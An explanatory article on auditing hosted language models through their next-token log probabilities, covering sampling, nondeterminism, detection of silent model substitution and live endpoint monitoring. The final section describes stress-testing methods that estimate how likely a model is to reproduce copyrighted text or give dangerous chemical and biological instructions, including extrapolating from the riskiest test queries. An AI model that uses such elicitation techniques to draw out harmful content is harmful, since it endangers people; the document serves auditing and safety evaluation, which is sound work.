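# Auditing hosted language models through their next-token probabilities, and what remains when providers withhold them

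## What a next-token distribution is and what an audit asks

A large language model writes text one piece, or token, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software around it picks one, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. Most people never see it because they use a hosted model, which a company (the provider) runs on its own machines. The provider receives requests at an internet address (the endpoint) and returns text. Users have to take on trust which model wrote the text, with what settings and under what instructions.

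Providers can save money by serving a smaller model than the one they advertise. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a provider that advertises the version of Meta's Llama with 405 billion parameters (the learned numbers, or weights, that make up a model) but quietly serves the version with 70 billion. They call this model substitution. It can happen without bad faith, for example when a provider under heavy load reroutes requests to a less busy variant. If the endpoint returns some of the probabilities along with the text, an outsider can check the provider's claim against them.

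### From prompt to sampled token

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example question "Where does the next AISTATS take place?", about a statistics conference. The provider's software first splits text into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The answer, "Tangier, Morocco", is four tokens: "Tang", "ier", the comma and "Morocco".

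Every next-token probability depends on all the text that comes before it, including text an auditor cannot see. Providers usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that is often hidden from the user, ahead of the user's question. Changing those instructions changes the answers even if the weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran under a modified system prompt for users of the platform X. Grok's makers blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Models that reason before they answer add more hidden text, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic typically withhold the reasoning tokens, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025).

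From the full sequence the model computes one raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output will be, then

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model's vocabulary has only four tokens, with logits of 4, 3, 2 and 0 for the first token of the answer. Real vocabularies often have more than a hundred thousand tokens.

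| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Logprob | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | 4 | 0.657 | −0.420 | 0.867 | 0.474 |
| Rabat | 3 | 0.242 | −1.420 | 0.117 | 0.287 |
| Lisbon | 2 | 0.089 | −2.420 | 0.016 | 0.174 |
| The | 0 | 0.012 | −4.420 | 0.0003 | 0.064 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token and a high one spreads it more evenly, but neither changes the ranking of the tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the top token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

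Before the draw, the software may also discard unlikely tokens. The documentation of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, defines three rules for this. The top_k rule keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, so top_k = 2 keeps "Tang" and "Rabat" here. The top_p rule keeps the most likely tokens that together make up a given share of the probability, and top_p = 0.8 keeps the same two. The min_p rule discards tokens whose probability is below a given fraction of the top token's. With min_p = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.066, which keeps "Lisbon" as well.

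The sampler then lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number, and picks the token whose interval contains it. A draw of 0.70 picks "Rabat". With top_k = 2, the sampler keeps only the two most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to 0.731 and 0.269, so the same draw picks "Tang". The model and its logits are identical in both cases, which is one reason an auditor can learn so little from a single answer.

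Someone can also alter the logits directly. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting called logit_bias that lets users add a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token. In the example, adding 2 to the logit of "Lisbon" raises its probability from 0.089 to 0.419, level with "Tang". A provider could do the same without the user seeing it. Such changes, which leave the weights alone and act while the model produces the answer, are called inference-time interventions. A hidden system prompt is another example.

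### What the endpoint returns

APIs usually report a probability as a logprob, its natural logarithm. A token with probability 1 has a logprob of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative logprobs. Logarithms suit long texts because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logprob is the sum of theirs. Logprobs also preserve all the information in the logits except for a constant added to every logit, which doesn't affect the probabilities. In the table, each logprob is the logit minus 4.42.

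Chauvin and colleagues define logprobs at a temperature of 1, and an auditor has to know whether the provider does the same. An auditor who expected −0.420 for "Tang" and received −0.143, the value at a temperature of 0.5, might accuse an honest provider of swapping the model.

Endpoints usually return only the top-k logprobs, the values for the k most likely tokens, rather than the full distribution. Here k is commonly between 5 and 20, and it is independent of the top_k setting above, which limits the tokens the software may draw. With k = 2, an auditor of the toy model would receive −0.420 and −1.420 and could work out that the remaining tokens share 0.101 of the probability, but not how they share it. A token near the cut-off may appear in one reply and be missing from the next. Chauvin and colleagues fill such a gap with the lowest logprob in the reply that lacks the token, since the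 token's true logprob cannot be higher.

How much the cut-off matters depends on which tokens the auditor needs. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) had models give yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics problems and used the probability of "yes" as a score. Using only the top 20 logprobs changed the score's AUROC (a measure of ranking quality on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) by less than 0.0001, because the verdict words were nearly always at the top of the list. A rare token that signals some unusual behaviour would not appear in the list as reliably.

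An endpoint may give logprobs for text that the model generates or for text that the auditor supplies. To score supplied text, the software runs the model on it and records the probability of each token given the tokens before it. vLLM has separate settings for generated and supplied text, logprobs and prompt_logprobs, and either will return logprobs for the entire vocabulary when set to −1. The inference software that NVIDIA documents in *Additional Outputs* also distinguishes between prompt and generated text. On OpenAI's endpoint, the logprobs setting covers only output tokens, with at most 20 alternatives at each position.

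Supplied text is much better for an audit than generated text. The auditor fixes every word of the context, so position 50 in one run is comparable with position 50 in another. When the model generates the text, two runs may pick different tokens, and all later probabilities are then conditioned on different contexts. Supplied text also lets an auditor measure the probability of a sentence that the model would almost never write by itself.

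Where an endpoint does not score supplied text, an auditor can instead ask the model a yes-or-no question about the text and compare the logprobs of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes using this method with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to test whether the context supported a proposed action. The paper calls this a weaker proxy, not equivalent to scoring the action itself. Under one wording of the question, the researchers had to drop five GPT-4o-mini cases because the cut-off left "yes" or "no" off the list.

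### Why the same model gives slightly different numbers

Logprobs can vary between identical requests, which complicates much of auditing. In August 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the logprob of a given token fluctuated around its average. This variation, usually called nondeterminism, cannot come from random sampling, because the model computes its logits before any token is sampled.

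Rounding is the underlying cause. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two fours first gives a total of 1008, which rounds to 1010. A language model performs enormous numbers of such sums, often in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008.

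This explains why the order matters but not why it varies between identical requests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and the company, attributes the variation to batching. Servers process several users' requests together, the number varies with the load, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation. A user's logprobs therefore depend, very slightly, on how busy the server was. The Thinking Machines post rejects another common explanation, that results vary because the many parallel units of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. Computing an answer ordinarily involves almost no operations whose result depends on which unit finishes first, and the same matrix multiplication,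 repeated a thousand times on a GPU, gave the same bits every time.

Thinking Machines backed this with an experiment. They gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When they used kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. These kernels were slower. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 with the faster of their two versions.

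Differences between servers are another cause. Providers use different GPUs and inference software, and successive requests may go to different machines. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services under greedy decoding and ran the same open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on their own hardware. The outputs never matched exactly. Mixture-of-experts models also send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025) notes that these sub-networks have limited capacity, so the other requests in the batch can affect which ones a token passes through.

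In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much next-token probabilities vary between repeated runs. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times each on four kinds of processor, one of them Huawei's, and compared the probabilities only up to the point where the texts diverged. About 90% of the top-ten probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1% moved by as much as five points. The variation was concentrated in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, grew with batch size, and hardly differed between models or processors. Since each model ran on a single GPU, the figures are probably a lower bound for large commercial systems.

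Probabilities fluctuate most in the middle of their range because of softmax. Fu and colleagues found that the logits fluctuate about equally at all probabilities. A small change in a token's logit changes its probability by roughly $p(1-p)$ times as much, which is largest at one half and vanishes at both ends. It changes the logprob by roughly $1-p$ times as much, so logprobs fluctuate most for improbable tokens. If the logit of "The" in the toy example rises by 0.05, its probability rises by only 0.0006 but its logprob rises by 0.049. The same change for "Tang" raises its logprob by only 0.017. Most tokens in a top-20 list are improbable, so most of the logprobs an auditor gets from an API are the noisier ones.

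An auditor has to recognise changes that matter against this background, and the hardest common one to recognise is quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Going from two bytes per parameter to one shrinks a model with 70 billion parameters from 140 gigabytes to 70. The coarser weights shift the logits a little. Repeated measurements can in principle separate this shift from nondeterminism, because nondeterminism scatters results around an average while quantisation moves the average itself. But a legitimate change of GPU or software can also move the average.

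### Three questions for an audit

An auditor can ask whether a hosted model is the one the provider promised, whether it has changed since the last check, and how it behaves. The same logprobs can help answer all three questions, but each requires a different comparison.

Cai and colleagues state the question about the promised model as a hypothesis test. Let $x$ be a prompt drawn from some collection $\pi$, and $y$ an answer. The endpoint produces answers with probabilities $P_{\text{actual}}(y\mid x)$, and the promised model would produce them with probabilities $P_{\text{spec}}(y\mid x)$, the reference distribution. The null hypothesis is an honest provider:

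$$H_0:\ P_{\text{actual}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{spec}}(y\mid x)\quad\text{for all }x\sim\pi$$

$$H_1:\ P_{\text{actual}}(y\mid x)\neq P_{\text{spec}}(y\mid x)\quad\text{for some }x\sim\pi$$

The probability of an answer is a product of next-token probabilities, so the auditor can test $H_0$ token by token, rejecting it if the distance between served and reference logprobs is too large. Taken literally, $H_0$ would be rejected for nearly every honest provider whose GPUs or software differ from the auditor's, so in practice the threshold has to come from the differences that honest set-ups show among themselves. If the threshold is too low, the test rejects honest providers, but raising it too far lets a lightly quantised model pass. *DiFR* points out that if everyone used the same device, software and deterministic kernels, the test would reduce to checking two lists of numbers for equality, but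 real deployments are far from that uniform.

The test also needs $P_{\text{spec}}$, which someone must compute by running the promised model. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the auditor can do this independently, given the right system prompt, settings and precision. If it is closed-weight, only the developer, or someone the developer gives access, can compute the reference. An outsider then has nothing to compare the endpoint's logprobs with, even if it returns 20 accurate ones at every position. Cai and colleagues therefore concede that their logprob check cannot work for proprietary models.

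Testing for change does not have this limit. Chauvin and colleagues compare an endpoint with itself, testing whether $P=Q$, where $P$ is the distribution at one time and $Q$ is the distribution at another. The earlier logprobs serve as the reference, so the auditor does not need open weights. However, the test does not show which model the endpoint was serving at the start. If the provider substituted a cheaper model before the first measurement and kept it in place, the test will not detect the substitution. A positive result also does not distinguish a new model from a new GPU.

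The auditor may not need a second distribution to answer the question about behaviour. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) presents a tool that colours each token of an answer by its probability, from dark green at 0.8 and above to red below 0.2, so that auditors without mathematical training can see where a model is "guessing". A low probability can mean that the model has no firm answer, but it can also occur when there are several good ways to begin the sentence.

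People who accept all this still disagree about what providers should do. Chauvin and colleagues want users to demand logprobs, above all for open-weight models, where a reference exists. Several large providers have instead restricted what their APIs reveal, after researchers showed that outsiders could reconstruct the full set of logits from API output. Others would verify the model without publishing logprobs, by testing the sampled text, admitting a trusted auditor, or relying on secure hardware or cryptographic proof. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most promising, but would also like providers to publish logprobs.

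## Detecting a changed or substituted model from its probabilities

The best argument for publishing logprobs is that an auditor learns far more from each query. A sampled token is one draw from the next-token distribution, and estimating a probability can take hundreds of draws. A logprob gives the probability directly, apart from a small error due to nondeterminism.

### How much one query reveals

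Suppose a promised model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. The provider quietly serves a slightly different model, which gives them 0.66, 0.23, 0.08 and 0.03.

| Token | Promised probability | Served probability | Promised logprob | Served logprob | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.357 | −0.416 | −0.059 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.23 | −1.609 | −1.470 | +0.140 |
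| C | 0.07 | 0.08 | −2.659 | −2.526 | +0.134 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.03 | −3.507 | −3.507 | 0 |

An auditor who sees only text has to ask the same question over and over and count the tokens. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much evidence each draw provides on average. With $P$ for the promised distribution and $Q$ for the served one, it is

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}=0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.66}+0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.23}+0.07\ln\frac{0.07}{0.08}+0\approx 0.0039\text{ nats}$$

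If an auditor fixes the rate of false alarms and uses the best possible test, the Chernoff-Stein lemma implies that the probability of missing the swap shrinks roughly as $e^{-nD}$. Here $n$ is the number of sampled tokens and $D$ is the KL divergence per token between the original model and its replacement, 0.0039 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Reducing that probability to 5% takes $\ln(20)/0.0039$, or about 770 tokens.

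Even this is optimistic, because the lemma describes only the long-run rate of decline. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) derives the error of the best test on sampled tokens when the change is small. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its formula gives a miss probability of about $\Phi(1.645-\sqrt{2nD})$ in this example, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 770 tokens the auditor would still miss the swap about one time in five. Reducing both error rates to 5% takes about 1,400 tokens. The best test also requires the auditor to know the served distribution in advance, and a real auditor doesn't know it.

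With logprobs, the auditor can directly measure the gap of 0.059 in the top token's log probability. If the noise in each reading is independent and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ readings has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping both error rates at 5% against a known reference then takes $(3.29\,\sigma/0.059)^2$ queries, which is one query if $\sigma$ is 0.01 and eight if it is 0.05. Counting sampled tokens would take as few queries only if $\sigma$ reached about 0.67, enough to roughly double or halve the reported probability. The same replies also include the gaps for B and C, which are more than twice as large.

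Runs of the same unchanged model can differ by as much as the gap in this example. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In one of their examples, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one answer and 46.64% in another to the same question, a logprob difference of 0.065. This difference is larger than is typical, because they chose a point where rounding errors had swapped the top two tokens.

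They also found more variation with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. Fu and colleagues found the opposite for batch size. An auditor therefore has to measure the noise level at each endpoint. Averaging removes only the noise that differs from query to query. If the auditor's own GPUs shift every reference value in the same direction, averaging more queries won't remove the shift.

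Still, tests that work without logprobs can miss quantisation, which saves providers money. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three such tests on quantised versions of three open models. None reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

### Log Probability Tracking

Log Probability Tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, measures the noise as part of the test. The auditor sends the single letter "x" as a prompt and requests one token of output with its top-k logprobs. The auditor repeats this to collect a batch of readings, then collects another batch later. The test uses only the logprobs, so it doesn't matter which token the endpoint samples.

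The auditor lists every token that appears in either batch and fills in the missing values. Then the auditor averages each token's logprob within each batch and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. For $m$ tokens, with $\bar a_i$ as the average logprob of token $i$,

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{before}}-\bar a_i^{\text{after}}\right|$$

In the four-token example, without noise, $S$ would be (0.059 + 0.140 + 0.134 + 0)/4, or 0.083. This average weights every token equally, however improbable it is, whereas the Kullback-Leibler divergence weights each token by its probability.

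The auditor uses a permutation test to judge whether $S$ is large. With ten readings in each batch, the auditor pools all twenty, splits them at random into two new groups of ten and recomputes $S$. After many such shuffles, the p-value is the share of them with an $S$ at least as large as the original. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and the original $S$ should be similar to the shuffled values. If it has changed, shuffling mixes old readings with new ones and $S$ shrinks. The auditor rejects the hypothesis of no change when the p-value falls below a chosen level, such as 5%.

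The test assumes very little about the distribution of the noise. If an endpoint's logprobs fluctuate widely, the shuffled data will also produce large values of $S$, so the unshuffled value has to be larger to count as evidence of a change.

Chauvin and colleagues reason that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and quantisation typically alter all of a model's weights, so nearly any prompt should reveal the change. Even a change aimed at a model's answers about medicine should therefore affect its reply to "x". The researchers tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens and kept "x" because the longest detected changes only about one percentage point better than the shortest.

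### TinyChange

Measuring the sensitivity of such a test requires changes of known size. Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark for this, TinyChange, from five open-weight models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each, 290 in all, in steps that double in size:

- ordinary fine-tuning on between 1 and 512 examples, one example per step;
- the same with LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights;
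- pruning, which sets a fraction of the weights to zero, from about one in a thousand up to all of them, choosing either the smallest weights or random ones;
- random noise added to every weight, over a range of sizes.

The fine-tuning examples were real user conversations with GPT-4. The researchers chose them because they resemble what such models already produce, which makes the fine-tuning hard to detect.

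They ran the models in vLLM and mixed the test prompts with 48 random user prompts at a time to imitate the shifting batches of a busy server. For comparison, they also ran two methods that use only the returned text. Model Equality Testing compares the wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts, and the other method compares accuracy on 100 multiple-choice abstract algebra questions. Each test used ten samples per prompt from the original model and ten from the altered one.

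| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | Input tokens per test | Output tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 | 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 | 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 | 20,000 | $146 |

The paper's claim of a 1,000-fold saving comes from comparing $0.14 with $146. The saving over the algebra questions is more than 2,000-fold. The evidence that Log Probability Tracking saves money is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate overall, because its accuracy interval overlaps considerably with that of the algebra questions.

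The yearly costs assume hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices, and the token counts imply that $0.14 pays for one query an hour. A full test with ten readings on each side would therefore need twenty hours of data. Ten fresh queries every hour would cost about $1.40 a year. The costs of all three methods scale in the same way, so the ratio between them holds, but it compares Log Probability Tracking only with the text-based methods of the time. In their later paper, Chauvin and colleagues describe a test on sampled text that reaches an AUROC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year, on a version of TinyChange with nine models and some fainter changes. Log Probability Tracking still scored somewhat higher, but access to log probabilities now saves an auditor much less money than the original comparison suggests.

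Log Probability Tracking's advantage in sensitivity is clearest for pruning. If an AUROC of 0.9 counts as good detection, Model Equality Testing reached it only when half of the weights were removed, and the algebra questions when a sixteenth were. Log Probability Tracking reached it with about one weight in a thousand removed, the smallest amount in the benchmark. It also detected ordinary fine-tuning after a single update based on one conversation.

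Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which the researchers attribute to how little it moves the weights. In the smallest Qwen model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by $1.3\times10^{-5}$, while one step of LoRA moved them by $4.3\times10^{-9}$, about 3,000 times less. It took 256 steps of LoRA to move the model about as far as one ordinary step. The claim of sensitivity to a single step of fine-tuning therefore holds only for ordinary fine-tuning.

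TinyChange also omits quantised models, smaller models substituted for larger ones and altered system prompts, which are some of the changes a suspicious customer would worry about most. A substitution should be comparatively easy to detect, since replacing a 405-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one alters the output far more than one training step does. It is less certain how reliably the method detects an 8-bit quantised version, because the benchmark's added random noise only loosely resembles rounding errors, which depend on the weights and the number format.

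### What monitoring of live endpoints found

Because the queries are so cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, collecting over 1.7 million responses. For each endpoint, they compared 24 consecutive readings with the next 24, about one day against the next, and tracked $S$ over time.

Nobody outside the companies knew when a model had really changed, so the researchers set a strict threshold. They reported a change only if $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the average logprob moved by 1, which corresponds to a token becoming 2.7 times more or less likely. This threshold would have missed the swap in the four-token example, where $S$ was 0.083. The live results therefore count only large shifts, and they don't show how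 often providers make the small changes that the method can detect in the laboratory.

There were 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers. The rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had nine changes across 14 endpoints, Chutes had 11 across 71, and OpenAI had none across 19.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because the published weights stay the same. The count is high partly because most of the monitored endpoints belonged to companies that host such models. But the rates also differed, with three changes in about 11 endpoint-years at OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and xAI combined, and 34 in about 31 endpoint-years at the other seven companies.

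The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of this establishes that a provider cheated anyone, since new GPUs or new inference software can produce the same signal as new weights. One of the changes at Chutes looked harmless because the decoded tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial edit to the tokenizer.

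Confirmed cases are rare. In early 2026, the same group's monitoring of sampled text detected a change in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, hosted by Together AI. According to the company's public changelog, it had begun redirecting requests for that model on January 29 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, describes the switch as silent, though publicly announced. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have received the new model's answers while still requesting the old model by name.

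Averaging is less effective at detecting faults that affect only some requests. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If 16% of replies have a fault that lowers a token's logprob by 1, the average falls by only 0.16, but an auditor who plotted the individual readings would see two clusters. Providers can also substitute a model for only some requests, and *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that no single response reveals this when the endpoint returns only text. With logprobs, one reply from the wrong model may be enough to reveal the substitution if the two models' logprobs differ by much more than the noise.

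The method works only on endpoints that return logprobs, and most do not. When Chauvin and colleagues queried the 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 710 responded and 164 of those (23%) returned logprobs. Providers can also make the queries more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At GPT-4.1's prices, this makes each query about 12 times as expensive, but hourly monitoring still costs less than two dollars a year.

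### Comparing with a reference and comparing with the past

If a model has open weights, the auditor can run an answer from the endpoint through a downloaded copy and compute a reference distribution at every position. A single answer of a few hundred tokens therefore yields a few hundred comparisons.

Comparing an endpoint's logprobs with ones the auditor computes can reveal a substitution that has been in place since the first day, and can suggest what the provider is serving instead. An auditor can compute logprobs for an 8-bit version, a 4-bit version and a smaller model of the same family, and see which fits the endpoint's values best. Complete logits provide further clues, because each model's last layer constrains them to a characteristic shape.

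*IMMACULATE* (2026) tested whether an auditor can tell honest serving from cheaper substitutes by comparing next-token distributions with those of a full-precision reference. It measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the four-token example, this distance is 0.04. Honest serving in the 16-bit format BF16 rarely produced large distances. Serving with 8-bit quantisation raised the share of distances above 0.1 by several orders of magnitude, and substituting another model raised it further. An auditor can therefore check many positions for occasional large distances, without needing a visible gap at every one. However, this result depends on complete distributions, and a public endpoint returns at most a short list of token probabilities.

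An open-weight model has more than one valid reference. *API-TAIL* points out that honest providers run the same model in many configurations, each of which shifts the output. A fair auditor has to reproduce the configurations an honest provider might use and accuse the provider only if the endpoint matches none of them. Computing a reference also takes substantial hardware, since the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

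Comparing an endpoint with its own past, the usual option for a closed-weight model, is cheaper and avoids some confounders. A hidden system prompt or an unusual GPU affects earlier and later readings alike, so the auditor doesn't need to know about it. Any shift larger than the endpoint's usual noise then indicates that something has changed.

The live monitoring compared adjacent days, which suits sudden changes but could miss gradual ones. If a provider moved a small share of its traffic to a new model each day for a month, each day would look much like the one before. An auditor who compared each day with a fixed baseline from the first week would see the difference accumulate, although the effects of ordinary hardware upgrades would accumulate too.

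Comparing logprobs over time can also keep an assessment done by other means useful for longer. Chauvin and colleagues mention regulators, who assess a model once and then assume that the API keeps serving it. If a regulator records logprobs on the day of the assessment, stable readings later are evidence that the assessment still applies, and a jump is a reason to repeat it.

If a developer and a cloud company both offer a closed model and return logprobs, an auditor can run the same test on the cloud company's endpoint, using the developer's as the reference. The two endpoints probably run on different hardware and software, so a small difference would prove little, but a large one would need an explanation.

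Chauvin wants providers to return logprobs and to announce every change to a model or its infrastructure. He asks for logprobs especially for open-weight models and models behind the frontier, because he sees no threat of model theft there.

### What top-k truncation hides

Among the endpoints that returned logprobs, those from Fireworks and Azure gave the top 5 tokens, xAI's gave the top 8, and the rest gave the top 20. An auditor can see probability move into or out of such a list, but not among the tokens outside it.

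Such movement can be larger than changes the auditor sees. Suppose the promised model again gives 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and the served model swaps the last two, giving 0.70, 0.20, 0.03 and 0.07. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is now 0.034 nats, nearly nine times that of the earlier example. If the endpoint returns only the top two logprobs, both models produce the same list, however many queries the auditor makes. Sampled text would distinguish them, in about 90 tokens by the formula that gave 770 before. An auditor with short lists therefore benefits from keeping the sampled tokens too.

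In the extreme case, a change could raise a rare token's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred thousand. The token would be ten thousand times likelier but still too improbable for most top-20 lists, and the other tokens' probabilities would fall too little to notice. If the token began an instruction to delete a file, or a sentence from a copyrighted book, the auditor might care about it more than about any token on the list. The auditor's best remedy is to use a different prompt that makes the token likely enough to appear on the list.

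Truncation also makes some large visible changes look smaller, because Log Probability Tracking gives a missing token the lowest logprob still listed. If a token's logprob falls from −5 to −12 and the lowest listed value is −6, the test records a drop of 1 instead of 7. The rule is cautious because it avoids recording changes that didn't happen.

An auditor who requests only one token of output can miss more changes. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens its answers at busy times by raising the probability of the special token that ends a reply. At the start of an answer, that token is normally far too unlikely to appear on the list, and the probabilities of the tokens on the list barely change. The change would show up later, wherever the model could reasonably stop, so an auditor who suspects it has to pay for longer replies or supply a text that is already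 complete.

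## Measuring a model's behaviour from its probabilities

Logprobs can also show how a hosted model behaves, even if only the provider knows which model it is. An auditor can use them to estimate how likely the model is to answer a question harmfully, test whether a loan applicant's sex changes its answer, judge how far to trust its confidence, and check whether it has memorised the test on which its developer advertises a high score.

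### The cost of counting

Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer with probability $p=0.001$. An auditor who collects $n$ answers and counts the harmful ones gets an estimate with a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

Estimating a probability of 0.001 with a relative standard error of 10% takes $0.999/(0.001\times 0.1^2)$, or about 100,000 samples. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for a reliable estimate at this probability. A 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once requires about 3,000 samples. If the answer is a single token on the top-k list, one query returns its logprob, −6.908. An error of 0.05 in that logprob changes the probability by only about 5%, so one query is enough unless nondeterminism is fairly large.

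Such rare answers matter because providers handle so many requests. A model that received this question a million times a day would give the harmful answer about 1,000 times, but an auditor who asked it 100 times would have a 90% chance of never seeing that answer.

### Answers of more than one token

For a longer answer, the auditor multiplies the probabilities of its tokens using the chain rule:

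$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The probabilities of an answer's three tokens, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.05, multiply to give the answer a probability of 0.001. An endpoint that scores supplied text returns all three logprobs in one query.

The probability of a sequence covers only one exact wording, but a model can usually say the same thing in many ways. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and found a probability of 0.1431 that it would continue with the exact text. Two other continuations, nearly identical to the original, had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, for a total of 0.3579 across all three. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) produced one of the near-copies, so a test that used it would have recorded no exact match.

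Adding up every near-copy is not feasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has this many versions that differ in at most two tokens:

$$\sum_{r=0}^{2}\binom{50}{r}31{,}999^{\,r}\approx 1.25\times10^{12}$$

Cooper and colleagues instead search for the most likely continuations. Their program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each by its 40 most probable next tokens, keeps the best 20, and repeats. It then adds up the probabilities of the continuations that are close enough to the original. The total is a lower bound, since any version the search missed could only add to it. For one passage with a probability of about 0.01, the search found 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, using roughly as much compute as 20 samples.

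### Harmful answers

Two harmful answers may share hardly any words, so there is no original text to search around. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, mostly accepted this limitation for the sake of speed. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they computed the probability that a Claude model would reply with one fixed sentence of instructions, or the probability of a key word within that sentence. Computing either probability takes a single pass through the model.

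One way to forecast the probability that the riskiest query in a large deployment will produce a given sentence is to extrapolate from a small test. The method assumes that the sentence's logprob under the riskiest query moves towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. For example, if the logprob is −13.8 (one in a million) for the riskiest of 100 queries and −9.2 (one in ten thousand) for the riskiest of 1,000, it moves a third of the way to zero at each step. The forecast is then −6.1 for 10,000 queries and −4.1, a probability of about 1.7%, for 100,000.

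The researchers fitted this relationship to the ten riskiest queries in tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, then forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A tester who only read the answers could not have made such forecasts, because nearly all the answers would have been harmless.

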